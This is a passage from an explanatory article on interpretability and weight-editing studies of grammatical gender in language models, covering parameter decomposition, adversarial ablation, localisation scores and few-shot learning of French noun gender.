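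Drechsel and colleagues compared the weights of their German edits with one another, which shows that the edits overlap but not whether editing random positions would work. Drechsel and Herbold compared pruned versions of GRADIEND with the unpruned one and showed that pruning preserves most of the result. Randomly pruning to the same size, with α chosen separately, would show how much the ranking contributes.

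Chintam (2023) warns in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* that causal methods for finding the relevant parts of a model are sensitive to the choice of dataset. An editor could therefore select the weights again using a second set of sentences. If the two selections had little in common, the chosen weights would be specific to the sentences rather than to gender.

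### How many components predict "her"

Random controls compare one set of weights with another, but they don't show how many parts of a model contribute to a prediction. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

The researchers split each weight matrix into a sum of simple components. Each component has a read direction and a write direction. It adds the write direction to the layer's output, scaled by how strongly the layer's input matches the read direction. The researchers trained the components to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one prediction.

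One test sentence was "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for a small set of components that could support this prediction and then removed the rest in three ways:

| Components kept | Others removed completely | Others reduced by random amounts | Others reduced in the most harmful way found |
|---|---|---|---|
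| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The last column shows the result of adversarial ablation, in which a search algorithm tried to make "her" as unlikely as possible by adjusting how much of each remaining component to remove. If the 150 components included everything relevant, the probability should have stayed near 0.586. It fell to 0.443, so some of the other components also matter.

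Removing everything else raised the probability above its original value because it removed components that favour other words, so complete removal is a misleading test. By that test alone, six components would seem to explain the prediction, but they fail entirely under adversarial ablation.

The six components do reveal two important routes. One carries the female gender of "princess" to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. When the researchers removed a single component of the first route from the full model, its top prediction changed from "her" to "his". So a very small part of a model can control a choice that many other parts contribute to.

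The researchers repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown". They found 160 components for "his", and 95 of the 150 from the first sentence were among them at the same positions, so the two pronouns share much of the computation. When they ran the princess sentence with only the six main components from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to "his" unless something signals a woman.

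These results come from a few sentences and a very small model, but they are a reason to doubt that gender is stored in a handful of weights. Even an edit to only six components can be dense when measured in weights. A component usually has a nonzero value at every position in its matrix, so changing one can slightly change the whole matrix.

### A hand edit to one component

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one component by hand to change how the model completes emoticons such as ":)" and ":o". They found six components in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon but weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the read direction of one of these components and replaced its write direction with one that strongly favours "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

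This edit's effect depends on the input by design. The component it uses is nearly inactive outside emoticons, whereas Syed's edit changed weights on channels that are always active. An equivalent edit for German would need a component that responds to masculine subjects but not to feminine indirect objects.

The edit still changed the model's other predictions. The researchers measured these side effects both within 20 tokens of an emoticon and across the whole dataset. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters for the same matrix to predict "o", with a penalty for changing anything else. Adapters trained on ten examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit near emoticons but larger ones across the dataset. Adapters trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects on both measures.

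With enough examples, directly penalising unwanted changes contained the edit better than relying on knowledge of what a component does. The researchers call their test preliminary and the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few components that deal only with them. They suggest that a different write direction, chosen to avoid disturbing the final layer, might reduce the side effects.

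### Comparing intended and unintended changes

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, combine a measure of containment with a random control. They work with features, recurring patterns in a model's activations that a separate network has learned to detect. The features are general ones, not specifically about gender. For each target feature, the researchers delete the components that seem to affect it most and calculate:

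- localisation = change in target features ÷ (change in target features + change in all other features)

A score of 1 means that only the target features changed. The researchers then delete the same number of random components and divide the first score by the score from this random deletion. A ratio above 1 means that the chosen components were better than random ones.

Using their own decomposition method, Cao and colleagues found that the ratio for a single target was 3.1 in GPT-2 small, 2.7 in Gemma-2-2B and 6.7 in Qwen-3-8B. With the method from Bushnaq and colleagues, it was 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, no better than random. Cao and colleagues tested only one matrix in each model, but the result is a reason for caution about applying the findings from the 67-million-weight model to larger ones.

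An edit can also have a high ratio and still be poorly contained. In Qwen-3-8B, the localisation score behind the ratio of 6.7 was only 0.053, meaning that about 5% of the total change was in the target feature. The edit was much better than random but far from isolated, so readers need both numbers.

The same calculation works for German articles if gender-case cells replace features. For the edits from "der" to "die" in the masculine nominative, the figures that Drechsel and colleagues report imply that 51% of the total rise in "die" was in the target cell for ModernGBERT and 91% for EuroBERT. These scores count only the three cells where "der" is correct. Scores for all twelve cells would be lower if "die" also changed in the other nine. Changes in log-odds would give a fairer score than changes in probability, and a random edit with the same shift in the target cell would provide the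 baseline.

### A new French noun and the word "le"

Learning the gender of one noun can also change the weights of other words. In *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) taught invented French nouns to two small models, a transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads one word at a time). They built each noun's embedding by averaging the embeddings of two similar nouns with opposite genders, such as *bague* ("ring", feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine).

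The researchers then updated the models' word embeddings, and no other weights, with a single gradient step on one to ten sentences that revealed the new noun's gender, for instance through "le" or "la". Afterwards, they tested whether the models chose the right form of a different word, such as the adjective *vert* or *verte* ("green").

Both models applied the new gender in these unfamiliar contexts. After one example with an article, the LSTM chose the right adjective 96.5% of the time for masculine nouns and 82.4% for feminine ones. The transformer learned more slowly but reached 98.0% and 88.6% after several examples. The models must therefore link different signs of gender rather than memorise each combination of words.

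The largest weight changes were mostly in the new noun and the other words of the training sentences. But in the transformer, the embedding of "le" also changed substantially, even when the sentences did not contain "le" and the noun was feminine. Word frequency alone does not explain this, because "la" is slightly more common in the training text and changed much less. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the transformer may group words by gender instead of treating gender as a property of the noun alone.

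A simpler explanation for part of the change may be that both models use the same embeddings for input and output. If the transformer gives "le" a high probability where the sentence has another word, the standard loss lowers the score of "le" and so changes its embedding, regardless of how the model represents gender. But the LSTM showed no comparable change, so the shared embeddings may not be the whole explanation.

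The researchers propose repeating the experiment while allowing only the new noun's embedding to change. If the transformer learned the noun's gender equally well, the change to "le" would be a side effect that an editor could prevent by freezing that word's weights.
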